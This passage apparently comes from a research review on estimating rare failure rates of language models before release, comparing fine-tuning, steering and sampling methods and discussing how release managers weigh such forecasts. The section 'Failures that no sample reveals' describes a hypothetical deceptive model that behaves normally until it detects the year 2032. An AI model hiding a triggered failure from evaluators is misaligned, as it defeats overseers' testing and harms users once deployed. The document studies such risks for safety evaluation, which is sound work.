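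No method was accurate while using little compute. Giving the model special instructions took little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model. The simplest training method, fine-tuning the model on examples of the failure, kept improving and matched those results after about a million runs. None of the more elaborate training methods from earlier work clearly outperformed it. But fine-tuning requires existing examples, and finding 100 examples of a 1-in-100,000 behaviour takes about 10 million answers, which is the sampling these methods were meant to avoid.

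On one task, the model explained the meaning of a phrase and swore only once in about 18,000 answers. After 3.7 million runs, fine-tuning gave a plausible definition containing a swear word. Steering, which changes the model's internal activity, gave mostly meaningless strings of letters. Angell and colleagues used steering for their estimates, and Xun and colleagues found that methods with more realistic examples also gave more accurate rates. That finding is a reason to check estimates based on steering, though it comes from one very small model. Blending a method's output with the original model's made the examples more realistic, and Angell and colleagues had also done this.

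All the methods did worse on two behaviours that only an AI judge could recognise: encouraging suicide and claiming to have a body. The benchmark also used prompts fixed in advance, so it does not show how to find the prompts that cause a failure.

Even a perfect set of example failures could mislead a manager about how often a model fails. Ten typical failures look the same whether the model fails once in 100 answers or once in a million, so the manager also needs the failure rate.

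### Failures that no sample reveals

Some failures could escape all of these methods. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No conversation from 2026 would trigger the failure, and there might be no near misses to extrapolate from. A simulation could also pass every check against real use until 2032.

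Hilton argued that examining a model's internal workings is more promising for such cases than looking only at its answers. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents the internal approach as a possible defence against deceptive models. But the evidence so far comes from the very small models that Wu and Hilton studied, where the internal method was less accurate than importance sampling.

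### How decision-makers might use the estimates

A manager who reads one of these estimates is deciding from description and may overweight the risk. In the first experiment by Tiede and colleagues, people who read the odds had an estimated γ of 0.81. If the same weighting curve held for a probability of 1 in 100,000, they would treat it as about 1 in 11,000, or nine times as likely as it is. But the curve comes from much larger probabilities, so applying it here is also an extrapolation, and the ninefold figure is a guess. Managers might instead ignore so small a risk.

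A ninefold exaggeration would also be no larger than many errors in the forecasts themselves. Suppose a forecast of 1 in 100,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Over ten million uses, the model might then produce from 10 to 1,000 harmful answers. A manager who acts as if the rate were 1 in 11,000 would be too cautious if the forecast is correct, but about right if it is ten times too low. Researchers can't tell whether someone overweights such a risk without knowing how much that person trusts the forecast.

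How a developer expresses the estimate could matter as much as its accuracy. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 answers can also be stated as a 0.001% chance per answer, a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100,000 answers, or an average of 100 failures in ten million answers. All four are correct, but a manager might dismiss the 0.001% figure and delay a release because of the 63% figure.

The studies in this section measured how accurate the estimates were, not how managers responded to them. The closest evidence on their use comes from OpenAI, which says that results from Deployment Simulation have informed its safety measures and deployment decisions, but does not say how much they influenced them. The company also acknowledges that occasional large errors make it hard to know whether a predicted increase is real, which would give managers a good reason to discount an alarming forecast.

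People can also give a stated rate too little weight, as participants did in the age-guessing task by Kovach and colleagues. Release managers have more time and more at stake than those participants, so they may behave differently. A developer could check by recording each forecast, the decision that followed and the rate measured after release. Over many releases, these records would show how reliable the forecasts were and whether managers gave them too much or too little weight.
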